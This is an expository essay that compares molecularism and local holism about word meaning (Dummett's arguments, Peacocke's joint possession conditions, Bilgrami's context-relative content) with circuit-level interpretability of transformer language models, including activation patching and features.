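# Molecularism and local holism about meaning, and the modular structure of language models

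## What do atomism, molecularism and holism say, and what are circuits and features?

Molecularism is the view in the philosophy of language that a word's meaning depends on a limited set of other words or inferences, and that this set is the same in every context. It lies between two more extreme views, atomism and global holism. Atomists hold that no word's meaning depends on any other word, and global holists hold that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. Local holism is another intermediate view, on which meanings depend on one another within small clusters that are largely separate.

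Philosophers developed these views with human speakers in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now produce fluent text too, and researchers can record and change the numbers computed inside many of them. Some report finding small groups of parts that produce particular behaviours, which seems at least superficially like what a molecularist or a local holist would hope to find. Judging the resemblance requires terms for describing both meanings and networks.

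### Meanings

Someone who understands the word "brother" will infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". The pattern of such inferences is the word's inferential role, and some philosophers identify the word's meaning with that role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, which supplies the example, traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and credits the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version. Because a hammer and the word "abracadabra" both have uses but no meaning, the theory counts only use in inference. Inferences connect sentences, so a word's role is whatever it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

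One reason to include inference in an account of meaning is that merely responding to things does not seem enough for understanding. A thermostat responds to temperature without understanding anything about it. A person who understands "red" can pick out red things, but also knows that red things are coloured and not blue.

Atomists are not persuaded by this. They usually explain meaning by causes. On their view, "cat" means what it does because of a causal link between cats and the word, not because of what the speaker infers about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) points out that this approach looks more natural for "cat" than for "unless" or "quickly", which people don't say on their own in the presence of the relevant object.

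Molecularists hold that some of a word's inferences, but not all, are constitutive, meaning that they help to fix what the word means. Their stock example is "kill", which they tie to "cause" and "die". The inference from "Brutus killed Caesar" to "Caesar died" is constitutive. Inferring that Brutus committed a crime depends on a belief about the world, and two people who disagree about Roman law can still mean the same thing by "kill". *Holism* (Block 1998) gives further examples, such as "bachelor" as a man who has never married and "chase" as try to catch, and describes the molecularist's chosen inferences as a small part of the web that many different theories can share. It is hard to say which inferences belong to that part without relying on the disputed analytic/synthetic distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is.

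Global holists count all of a word's inferential links toward its meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "squirrel" is inferentially linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". Such chains eventually connect every word to every other, especially if one also counts inferences like the one from "is a squirrel" to "is not a building". A change in the meaning of any one word then changes the meanings of all the others.

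That startling conclusion grew out of reflection on scientific evidence. Hempel (1950) observed that "All flamingoes are pink" does not imply that a particular thing is pink until someone adds that the thing is a flamingo. Real hypotheses require many more added assumptions. The claim that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped implies nothing about what a person will see through a microscope unless one also assumes, among other things, the theory of the microscope. Hempel concluded that the meaning of a statement is reflected in all its logical relations to all the other statements in the language.

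A year later Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that statements about the external world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". When a prediction fails, a scientist can always save a favourite statement by giving up some other one. This is a claim about confirmation. Block explains that it leads to a claim about meaning only if one adds the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is its method of confirmation. Quine later described the 1951 wording as a needlessly strong statement of holism. Many readers took this for a retreat, but Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that Quine never changed his mind about the scope of holism.

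Even in the 1951 text, though, Quine grants that some revisions are local. Some surprising experiences would lead people to give up only their belief in the brick houses on Elm Street and a few other beliefs about that street. People could revise any belief, but they prefer to disturb as few as possible. This preference affects which beliefs they give up, but it doesn't limit what their words depend on for meaning. It does show that a thoroughly connected system can behave, most of the time, as if its parts were separate, a possibility that will also matter for networks.

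Critics worry about global holism because beliefs vary so much. If every belief a person holds helps fix the meaning of every word she uses, then two people who disagree about anything share no meanings, and nobody can change her mind about a claim. In Block's example, someone accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. By then the sentence's inferential role has changed, so she is rejecting a different claim from the one she accepted.

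Some holists reply that similar meanings are good enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that measuring how similar two people's meanings are would require counting the inferences they share, and two inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts. Molecularism, a middle position, is meant to avoid this problem by holding that only a few inferences fix a word's meaning. People could then share the few that fix the meaning of "kill" and disagree about everything else. Michael Dummett, who doubted that anyone could learn a holistic language bit by bit, took this position.

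Language models have given holists a new argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in October 2026, lists among the routes to holism the theory that an expression's meaning lies in its pattern of occurrence across a body of text, which people typically associate with these models. If the theory is right, global holism is the natural first guess about what the models' words mean, though their internal structure may or may not fit it.

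### Networks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

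What happens in between is easiest to picture in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as the token's own vector. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back in, so that at any point

residual stream = the token's starting vector + everything the earlier layers have added.

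The stream is a shared channel that the layers use to pass on information. It does no processing itself, and what one layer writes there stays until another layer removes it.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks write to the stream. An attention head takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of a later one. To complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", a model needs information about the Colosseum at the last position, and only attention heads can carry it there. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their results separately. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It contains neurons, hidden units that each respond to some pattern in the stream and add a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the response. Heads and whole MLP blocks are the network's components.

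This design allows a model's contents to be separate or entangled. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can write to the same stream without affecting each other's information. But the stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Training determines how far a particular model keeps its contents separate, and researchers have to examine the model to find out.

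Researchers also have to decide what to look at. Components are convenient but coarse. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that a single head or block plays many unrelated roles across different texts. Neurons are finer, but one neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that stand for something a person can describe, such as a city or the opening of an acronym. To find features, they train a second network to rebuild the first one's activations by combining a few candidate features at a time from a very large set.

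The rebuilding is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP neurons of an 18-layer model with features, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Neurons may also be more useful units of analysis than researchers used to think. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features extracted with sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for this purpose, and they traced circuits directly in neurons.

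A circuit is a small set of components, neurons or features, with their connections, that causes a given behaviour. One circuit described by Ameisen and colleagues completes the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" when the prompt already contains the N. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter, those feed another that promotes "DAG", and the model outputs "DAG". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test whether a circuit's parts are enough for the behaviour, and don't claim that they are the smallest such set.

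### Interfering with a network

The simplest way to test whether a part matters is ablation. A researcher replaces the part's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks how the model's output changes. Ablation is imprecise because activations carry many pieces of information at once, such as that the sentence is in English, is about the Colosseum, and states a location. Damaging any of these could spoil the answer.

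Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces an activation with the one that the same part produced on a different prompt, which tests only the effect of the difference between the two prompts. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower. They run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its state at layer 20, at the token "Tower". Then they run the Colosseum prompt and insert the saved state at the same layer, which changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

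Researchers often measure such effects with the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival. Suppose the unpatched model gives "Rome" 15 and "Paris" 11, a difference of +4. If the patched run gives them 10 and 13, the difference is −3, so patching that one state lowered it by 7. Most patches have smaller effects, and a head that shifts the difference by half a point may still count as part of the circuit.

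The direction of the patch also affects how large a circuit looks, because one direction tests which parts are necessary and the other tests which are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If a researcher puts activations from a run on random words into the run on "Nobel Peace", spoiling either the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so both are necessary. If she instead puts activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into the run on random words, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing, so only the neuron is sufficient by itself.

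The size of a circuit also depends on which prompts are compared. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden reveals the parts that treat the two differently, but not the parts that do the same job for both, such as those that determine that the answer should be a country. Closely matched prompts therefore tend to produce small circuits, so a small circuit may reflect the similarity of the prompts rather than a boundary in the network, and is weak evidence that meanings are bounded.

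Patching one part at a time also leaves open how parts depend on each other. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching a single head generally cannot show whether its contribution would stay the same after a change to a head further upstream. They therefore changed both heads in a well-known circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In the median run, changing the upstream head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. The later head's contribution hardly depended on the upstream head in this one pair, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

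### The question

A molecularist says that the meaning of "kill" depends on a few other words, and an interpretability researcher says that a model's answer "Rome" depends on a few attention heads and neurons. These claims have the same form, but the first is about inferences, which connect contents, and the second is about circuits, which connect components of a network. One component may serve many contents, or share a single content with many other components. Do the parts that researchers find in these networks bear on which middle position, if any, is true of the networks' words? If a researcher can alter what a model computes about the Colosseum without changing anything it computes about squirrels, has she learned that the meaning of its word "Colosseum" doesn't depend on its word "squirrel", or only where the model does the two computations?

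## Why did Dummett hold that meaning must be molecular?

The British philosopher Michael Dummett treated the question of whether one word's meaning depends on another's as a question about understanding. On his view, if the meaning of "Colosseum" depends on the meaning of "squirrel", nobody can understand "Colosseum" without understanding "squirrel". Dummett thought that an account of meaning has to explain what people know when they know a language. He argued against holism on that basis in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), "What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976) and *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991). The last of these grew out of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1976, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*.

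### The fragment thesis

Dummett introduces the issue by comparing dominoes with a substitution cipher. To know what a double three can do in a game of dominoes, a player must know which domino it is and all the rules of the game. She needs the same rules for every other domino. To decipher a word in a substitution cipher, like the dancing men in the Sherlock Holmes story, a reader needs to know only the symbols in that word. A holist thinks that sentences are like dominoes, because understanding any sentence requires knowing the whole language as well as the sentence's words and their order.

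Dummett thinks that sentences are more like words in the cipher, though he doesn't think anyone could understand just one of them. Someone who understands "That cow is lying down" must also understand "This cow is standing up" and "That horse is lying down". Dummett therefore accepts Wittgenstein's remark that to understand a sentence is to understand a language, but he adds that the language may be small. He holds that understanding a sentence requires knowing some fragment of the language, and that this fragment "could in principle constitute an entire language". People who could talk only about the postures of farm animals would still have a language.

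Some words in a fragment of a language can only be understood together. Dummett's examples are the basic colour words, the two words for the sexes, and the words that relate parents to their children. In other cases, understanding one expression requires understanding another, but not the reverse. For example, to understand what it means to call a person vindictive, one must first know what a vindictive act is. The vocabulary therefore forms a hierarchy, in which each group of words depends only on groups lower down.

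Cozzo (1994) makes the idea more precise in *Meaning and Argument*. One word presupposes another if understanding the first entails understanding the second. The relation is transitive, so if "vindictive" presupposes "act" and "act" presupposes "person", then "vindictive" presupposes "person". It is also non-symmetric, so two words can presuppose each other but don't have to. To understand a sentence, a speaker then needs to know only the fragment of the language that the sentence presupposes.

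Dummett holds that a group may contain only expressions that can always replace one another without turning sense into nonsense, so a holist cannot accept all this and declare the whole vocabulary a single group. "Red" can share a group with "green", for example, but not with "because". But the test may exclude too much. Gaifman, in *Is the “Bottom-Up” Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, observes that grasping "red" seems to include grasping that red is a colour and not a sound, which would make "red" depend on "colour", and "colour" perhaps on "sound" and "taste". Gaifman thinks that questions such as whether "animal" depends on "life" or "life" on "animal" stop having answers when pressed. Dummett needs answers, because "red" and "colour" are not interchangeable, and so one of them has to come lower in the hierarchy than the other. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík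 goes further, objecting that the fragments themselves reintroduce holism.

The thesis also has to avoid a circle. A word's meaning is what it contributes to sentences, but people work out what sentences mean from the words in them. Dummett breaks the circle by dividing the sentences that contain a given word into representative and derived ones. Understanding "fragile" consists in understanding representative sentences such as "That plate is fragile". "I'm afraid that I forgot that it was fragile" is a derived sentence. Understanding it requires already grasping "fragile" but is not part of grasping the word, since someone who couldn't talk about fear or forgetting could still fully understand "fragile".

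Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, finds a gap here. If a learner understands the representative sentences before she understands the words in them, she must understand each sentence as an unanalysed whole, and she cannot learn what a shared word means from such sentences, however many she understands. Pinto fills the gap with Neil Tennant's description of language learning. The learner guesses what several sentences mean and how they are put together, and the words that recur in them gradually acquire meanings. She then works from words to new sentences. This works only if her guesses about the words eventually settle down, and a holist can deny that they ever do. A holist can also deny that any principle separates representative sentences from derived ones, and the slippery slope from molecularism to holism begins with that denial.

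### The case of "and"

The fragment thesis is easiest to defend for the logical constants, which are words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Two kinds of rule govern "and". The introduction rule says when one may assert a sentence with "and" in it, and the elimination rules say what follows from such a sentence:

- Introduction: from A, together with B, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A. From "A and B", infer B.

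To verify "6 is even and 6 is perfect", a speaker checks that 6 is even, checks that it is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, 1 + 2 + 3), and applies the introduction rule for "and". She has to understand the two shorter sentences and the word "and", but no other logical constant and no sentence longer than this one. Dummett holds that "or" is likewise independent of "and" and "if". A molecularist need not claim this much independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates molecularism by tying "if" to "not" and "or".

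It is also easy to tell the representative sentences for "and" from the derived ones, because "and" is the main connective only in the representative ones. "If it is cold and it is windy, the match is off" is derived, since its main connective is "if".

The rules for "and" match each other, since the elimination rules let a speaker take out exactly what the introduction rule required her to put in. Dummett calls such a match harmony. Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", that lacks it. From A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. A speaker who knows that 6 is even can infer "6 is even tonk 7 is even", and from that she can infer that 7 is even. With "tonk" in the language, every sentence follows from every other. Dummett's provisional test for harmony is that adding a word to the language should never let speakers derive, from sentences without the word, a conclusion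 without the word that they could not derive before. "And" passes this test, but "tonk" fails it. Logicians call an addition that passes the test a conservative extension.

Dummett concedes that we cannot pick out the representative sentences for ordinary words as simply as we can for "and". Even "or" is difficult. By analogy with "and", a speaker should accept "A or B" only when she is ready to accept A or ready to accept B. Gaifman points out that she could then accept "Either it rained here a thousand years ago today or it didn't" only if she knew which, and he calls that absurd. The usual solution is to require only that she have some method of finding out in principle. This requirement leads to intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" does not hold for every sentence A. Dummett is willing to give up that much of classical logic, but someone who wants only a moderate view of how words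 depend on one another may well not be.

### Manifestation

Most speakers cannot say what they know about their words. Dummett's 1976 essay, as Vignolo (2010), in *Meaning, Classical Logic and Semantic Realism*, quotes it, requires theorists to explain such implicit knowledge through what speakers can do. Dummett is better known for turning this requirement against realism, the view that a sentence can be true even if nobody could ever find out that it is. Against holism, the argument goes as follows:

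1. Knowledge of a language is largely implicit. People use sentences correctly without being able to state what they know.
2. Crediting someone with implicit knowledge explains nothing unless one can say what the knowledge enables her to do.
3. A theory of meaning must therefore say, for each sentence, which practical ability amounts to knowing what it means.
4. According to the holist, what a speaker has to know in order to understand one sentence is the same as for any other, namely the whole language.
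5. The holist can therefore point only to the ability to use the whole language, and cannot say what it is to understand one particular sentence.

Weiss (2002), in *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, describes the choice as whether to ascribe knowledge of meaning "en bloc" or in "small chunks".

Even if every step is right, the argument does not prove molecularism about words, because step 3 concerns whole sentences. In the passage Vignolo quotes, Dummett says that a speaker's knowledge about individual words need show itself only in her use of sentences. A theorist could therefore pair every sentence with an ability and still not know how many other words "fragile" depends on.

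The weakest step is the move from 4 to 5. Suppose that John fails to understand "Alice thought that her uncle was a bachelor". Gaifman describes how a holist could trace the failure to one word. John understands "uncle", because he accepts that X is Z's uncle when he accepts that X is the brother of Y and that Y is Z's mother. He understands other sentences about what people think, so the grammar isn't the problem. But he sees no connection between "X is a bachelor" and "X is unmarried", and he makes mistakes with other sentences that contain "bachelor". Gaifman compares the procedure to finding a faulty component by trying it in other gadgets. The tester has to assume that John already understands much of the language, which a holist will readily accept. Holists can therefore identify particular abilities, and gaps in them, while maintaining that the whole network determines what "bachelor"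 means.

Pataut (2008), in *Holisme, anatomicité et hiérarchie*, argues that holism's main problem is that it leaves sentences unordered, though it may also ask speakers to take account of more sentences than anyone could survey. Even if a sentence depended on only a handful of others, nobody could say which part of the practice was responsible for its meaning unless some of those sentences came before others. Pataut therefore allows a sentence to depend on its own parts, and on other sentences that contain those parts, provided that these are no more complex than it is. If manifestation requires this kind of order, that supports Dummett's hierarchy more than it supports small fragments, since a large fragment can also be ordered in this way.

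Step 2 is also open to doubt. Vignolo distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the requirement. On the strong reading, knowing what a sentence means is a practical ability, which a theorist has to analyse. On the weak reading, a theory of meaning only has to fit the observed pattern of what speakers accept and reject. Gareth Evans, for example, took implicit knowledge to be an internal state that explains a speaker's behaviour. A holist can easily meet the weak requirement by testing one large theory against everything that speakers say and do.

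Dummett insists on the strong reading because he thinks understanding is conscious. Someone who understands what she hears differs from someone obeying a post-hypnotic suggestion, and a theory that only predicted her behaviour would leave out this difference. Gaifman replies that philosophers can respect the difference without reducing understanding to abilities, by explaining how understanding relates to other concepts. The dispute about holism doesn't require anyone to accept the strong reading, and a holist who does accept it can still resist step 5, as the case of John shows.

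### Learnability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument from learning to pages 597–600 of *Frege: Philosophy of Language*. It can be set out in four steps:

1. People learn a language in stages.
2. At each stage the learner really understands something, although there is much that she doesn't yet understand.
3. If understanding any sentence required knowing the whole language, a learner who knew only part of it would understand nothing.
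4. Holism is therefore false, and what the learner has mastered at each stage is a fragment that she can understand by itself.

Adults are in much the same position as learners, since no two of them know exactly the same words. Cozzo's *Does epistemological holism lead to meaning-holism?* gives the example of two people who can talk about the strawberries in a basket although one of them doesn't understand "hairdryer". Cozzo also considers a weaker holism, on which a difference elsewhere in the language might always affect the meaning of "strawberry", and nobody can rule out that it has. He argues that even then the two would have no good reason to think they understand each other.

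These examples rely on everyday judgements about who understands what, and Dummett himself warns against relying too heavily on such judgements. People would hesitate to say that someone understood statements of distance if she could measure distances but had no idea that they affect how long a journey takes. To understand that, she must also understand speeds and times, and soon she seems to need the whole language. Dummett replies that a theory of meaning has to explain mastery of the language as a whole and may divide the knowledge among words in whatever way works best, so it need not include everything people ordinarily expect of a competent speaker in the meaning of "distance". This is a good answer to the holist, but it slightly weakens Dummett's own step 2, which also rests on an everyday judgement about what a child has understood.

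Holists have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one, that there is no single language for the child to learn. She passes through a series of personal languages, or idiolects, and has completely mastered each one while she has it. This removes the difficulty in step 3, but it brings back the worry that people with different beliefs share no meanings. If they share none, it is hard to see how the child's mother can teach her anything.

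Gaifman has a better reply. The network that matters belongs to a community, and no individual masters all of it. To understand a word, a speaker needs an adequate piece of the network around it, and what counts as adequate depends on the purpose. Someone who accepts "Wombats are marsupials" with only a vague idea of either has a small piece that hardly connects with the rest. Gaifman compares understanding to driving. Nobody drives perfectly, but people often agree about who drives well or badly, and each state sets its own standard for a licence. On this view the child understands something at each stage, as claimed in step 2, and understands it better over time.

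A holist who takes this line rejects step 3. She still says that the whole language fixes what a sentence means, but no longer that a person must know the whole language to understand it. Similarly, a shopper can spend a ten-pound note without knowing anything about the banking system that gives it its value. The learnability argument refutes only the claim she has given up. Dummett would not separate these claims, because he thinks that a word's meaning just is what a speaker has to know to understand it. But that is a further premise, and facts about how children learn don't establish it. Tennant (1987), who is sympathetic to molecularism, complains in *Holism, molecularity and truth* that Dummett's conception of holism shifts with his reasons for rejecting it.

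The encyclopedia cites Bilgrami (1986), Dresner (2002) and Jönsson (2014) on the continuing debate about acquisition. Jönsson concludes from a formal model that holism generally helps language learning rather than hindering it. If that is right, Dummett cannot treat learnability as a general advantage of molecularism. But it would not by itself settle step 2, which is about what a learner understands halfway through.

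### Deduction

Dummett's third argument starts from a puzzle about proof that he set out in his essay "The Justification of Deduction". If an argument is valid, whoever establishes the premises has already done everything needed for the conclusion to be true. Yet people also learn things from proofs that they didn't know. *To Explain Deduction* (2017) describes the task as explaining what gives a deduction its epistemic force.

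The standard example is Euler's proof about the seven bridges of Königsberg, which shows that nobody can cross all of them in one continuous walk without crossing some bridge twice. Before Euler, people could have checked this by listing every possible route. Euler found a much shorter way. Dummett explains how the proof can be both valid and informative in roughly these steps:

1. Each sentence has a direct method of verification, which follows the sentence's structure. The direct way to verify "There are thirty desks in the classroom" is to count the desks, even if they stand in five rows of six.
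2. The direct method fixes what the sentence means, and it involves only sentences less complex than the original.
3. An argument is valid if anyone who could verify the premises directly could also verify the conclusion directly.
4. The argument can still be informative, because nobody need have carried out the direct verification. Euler's proof spares people the job of listing the routes.
5. A holist counts every way of establishing a sentence, however roundabout, as part of its meaning. A new form of argument may then change what the sentence means, and there is no earlier meaning by which to judge whether the argument is correct.

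On Dummett's view, the holist must accept whatever rules of inference a community adopts, and has no principled objection even to "tonk".

The first four steps give an attractive explanation, but Pinto doubts that it extends beyond mathematics. Outside mathematics, evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose that someone has good but fallible evidence against a sentence, and "tonk" gives her an argument for it. She could blame the conflict on the evidence instead of on "tonk", so the test for harmony becomes much less effective at exposing bad rules. Pinto also suspects that Dummett's way of explaining validity makes informativeness harder to explain. If a proof only follows existing connections and never gives people new concepts, it is hard to account for how much a proof like Euler's teaches.

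Dummett's own account also contains a difficulty. He says that if a new word makes it possible to derive old sentences from one another for the first time, then either the old sentences have changed their meanings or their use never fully determined what they meant. He also says that adding deduction to a language that had none cannot be a conservative extension, except perhaps when the word added is "and". Together, these claims imply that a fragment without deduction does not completely fix what its own sentences mean in the larger language. But according to the fragment thesis, such a fragment could be an entire language. Dummett can keep both claims only if he treats adding deduction as a special case.

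The argument against holism depends on step 5, which is too strong. Gaifman notes that people criticise and revise entrenched practices without first agreeing on foundations. They suspend some connections, keep others in place, and judge the result case by case. A holist can reject "tonk" in this way, because it would wreck everything else that people do with sentences. Cozzo's *Meaning and Argument* distinguishes whether people can understand a language from whether its rules are correct. Mathematicians understood seventeenth-century calculus and used it fruitfully, although its principles led to paradox. A molecularist can therefore say that a few rules fix a word's meaning without requiring those rules to be in harmony.

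The distinction between what a sentence means and all the ways of finding out whether it is true still stands. Archaeologists date the megaliths of Île Longue from levels of radioactivity, and Cozzo points out that their inference relies on physics and botany. A visitor who knows neither subject still understands the statement that the stones are about six thousand years old. Gaifman, though he defends holism against most of Dummett's objections, gives a clearer case. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem with concepts that nobody had in Fermat's day, but he proved the same statement Fermat made, and a pupil with a little school mathematics can understand it. If every method of proof contributed to a statement's meaning, Wiles would have proved a different statement.

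### Dependence in one direction

Fermat's theorem also supports the part of Dummett's position that Gaifman finds most convincing, the idea that some parts of a language depend on others but not vice versa. Nobody can understand the real numbers (which include numbers like √2 that are not fractions) without understanding the whole numbers, but people can understand the whole numbers without having heard of the real numbers, even though the two theories have many logical connections. In the same way, "Jane hopes that the bridge will withstand the earthquake" depends on "The bridge will withstand the earthquake", but not vice versa. Gaifman argues that a web of logical connections does not by itself show which parts depend on which, so a holist who begins with the web has to add this information.

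However, the order in which sentences depend on each other for understanding doesn't follow complexity as neatly as Dummett wants. He says that understanding a sentence never requires understanding a logically more complex one. Gaifman replies that the laws of physics help to give "force" its meaning, and these laws are far more complex than "The force is small". Dummett is willing to accept holism for the theoretical terms of a science, but he thinks everyday language is too different for the same to apply. Gaifman doubts that scientific and everyday language are so separate, and suggests that "war", "insurance company" and "point of view" behave much as "force" does.

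Dummett admits that an accurate holistic theory would often look like his own theory when applied to a small part of the language, just as Einstein's theory of gravity gives nearly the same results as Newton's in ordinary conditions. Physicists found phenomena on which the two theories of gravity disagree. Gaifman asks what the corresponding phenomena would be for meaning, and Dummett does not name any. He says that only a convincing non-holistic theory of meaning could definitively refute global holism, and that holists have yet to sketch a theory of their own.

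## What is local holism, and how can it come in degrees?

Dummett allowed that people can understand some words, such as the basic colour words, only as a group. His student Christopher Peacocke included such groups in the general theory of concepts he set out in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), and called them local holisms.

### Concepts that come in families

For Peacocke, a concept is both a part of people's thoughts and the sense of the word that expresses it, so his account of grasping a concept is also an account of understanding a word. According to *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig 1994), the account's most fundamental principle is that there is nothing more to a concept than what it takes to grasp it. A philosopher explains a concept by stating its possession condition, which is what a thinker must do to count as having it.

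Peacocke illustrates the method with "and". A thinker has this concept if she has some concept C for which she finds the usual introduction and elimination inferences compelling, such as the one from "p C q" to p. She must find them compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything else or needing anything else to justify them. The condition uses the letter C instead of "and" because an account of having a concept would be circular if it began by crediting the thinker with thoughts that contain that concept. Peacocke follows the same rule for "red". He uses the word to pick out the things a thinker responds to, but not to report what she thinks about them.

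This works for "and" by itself, but probably not for "mass". Suppose that having "mass" requires accepting that a body with more mass needs more force to reach the same acceleration. That is partly a thought about force, so the thinker must also have "force". But having "force" presumably requires accepting that a given force accelerates a body less if the body has more mass, which is partly a thought about mass. Neither condition breaks the rule, but together they explain having "mass" by having "mass". The solution is to state one condition for both:

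Mass and force are the concepts C₁ and C₂ such that, to have them, a thinker must meet the condition A(C₁, C₂).

Condition A describes how the thinker connects C₁ with C₂, and both with what she observes, without assuming that she already has either concept. Concepts that need a joint condition like this form a local holism. The holism is local because condition A need not mention unrelated things, such as squirrels or Australia.

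Block gives a reason to think that real theories contain such families. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" together, as they learn to solve problems, because nobody can define these terms in words the students already understand. The philosopher David Lewis proposed defining a theory's terms by their roles in the whole theory, which is close to what condition A does. Block uses the mechanics example to motivate holism in general, but it shows interdependence only among the terms of one theory.

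Peacocke later wrote of a "large circle of interrelated notions" that includes entitlement, knowledge and intentional content, as Rives notes in *Concepts* (2005). A philosopher who tries to explain any of these eventually has to bring in the others. This does not show that people can only grasp them together, since children talk about what they know long before they could follow a discussion of entitlement.

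A joint condition also has to settle which concept is which. In Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration, mass and acceleration could swap places without changing the result, so a thinker's acceptance of the law doesn't determine which of her concepts is "mass" and which is "acceleration". Condition A has to add something that applies to only one of them, such as that people can measure acceleration with a ruler and a clock. More generally, Ludwig finds it extremely implausible that a concept's role in someone's thinking usually leaves only one possible reference for it. The concept "and" is one of the most favourable cases for that idea. Adding a condition about measurement helps, but it also makes "mass" depend on more things.

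Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of atomism, rejects Peacocke's starting point. As Rives explains, Fodor thinks philosophers should first say what a concept is, and then explain having a concept as simply having that thing. On this view, a person has the concept of a desk if she has a mental symbol with the right lawlike connection to desks. She may maintain this connection by looking at desks or by carrying a gadget that lights up near them, and the symbol means the same either way. An atomist can therefore agree that everyone learns "mass" and "force" together, and regard Newton's theory as a sort of gadget that helps people's symbols respond to mass and force. Facts about learning support local holism only if, as Peacocke and Dummett both assume, what it takes to grasp a concept determines which concept it is.

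### Meanings that vary with the context

Akeel Bilgrami, in *Belief and Meaning* (1992), defends a kind of locality that changes from one conversation to the next, whereas Peacocke's families stay the same.

Bilgrami brings beliefs into meaning because he thinks reference alone cannot make sense of what people say and do. In *Reference and Naturalism* (1998), he uses Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who grows up in Paris and learns to say "Londres est jolie". Pierre later moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English, and says "London is not pretty", without realising that this is the city he heard about as a child. If the two names meant nothing more than the city, Pierre would be contradicting himself, yet he has made no mistake in reasoning. Bilgrami concludes that an account of what Pierre means must include how he thinks of the city, which is evident in the inferences he draws.

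But people can have very different beliefs about the same thing, as a dentist and a pastry cook do about sugar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bilgrami deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of content. The aggregate content of "sugar" depends on everything a person believes about sugar, and probably no two people share it. Its local content depends only on the beliefs that matter in the present context. When someone offers sugar with coffee, the only beliefs that matter are that it is sweet and that it has a certain colour, texture and taste. The dentist and the cook share these beliefs, so they mean the same by "sugar" in that context.

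In any single context, Bilgrami's view looks like molecularism, because a few beliefs fix a word's meaning. But molecularism holds that the same few beliefs fix it in every context, while Bilgrami lets them vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* therefore warns against confusing his view with Michael Devitt's "localism", which is a form of molecularism. To tell the two views apart, we would have to compare contexts, such as the same people talking about sugar over coffee and in a dental surgery.

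The main objection concerns conversations in which people don't already agree. Suppose a mother tells her neighbour that sugar makes children hyperactive. Her belief matters in this context and he doesn't share it, so they seem to start out meaning different things by "sugar". He could come to mean what she means only by accepting what she tells him. If he denies it, he is denying a different claim from the one she made.

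Bilgrami replies that the topic of a conversation is not part of its context. The local content of "sugar" includes only what both people accept, perhaps that it is the sweet stuff in biscuits, and they disagree about whether that stuff makes children hyperactive. The encyclopedia objects that such contents are less useful for explaining behaviour, because what people do in a dispute depends on their opinions about it. For example, the mother hides the biscuits because she believes sugar makes children hyperactive, and Bilgrami leaves that belief out of the local content.

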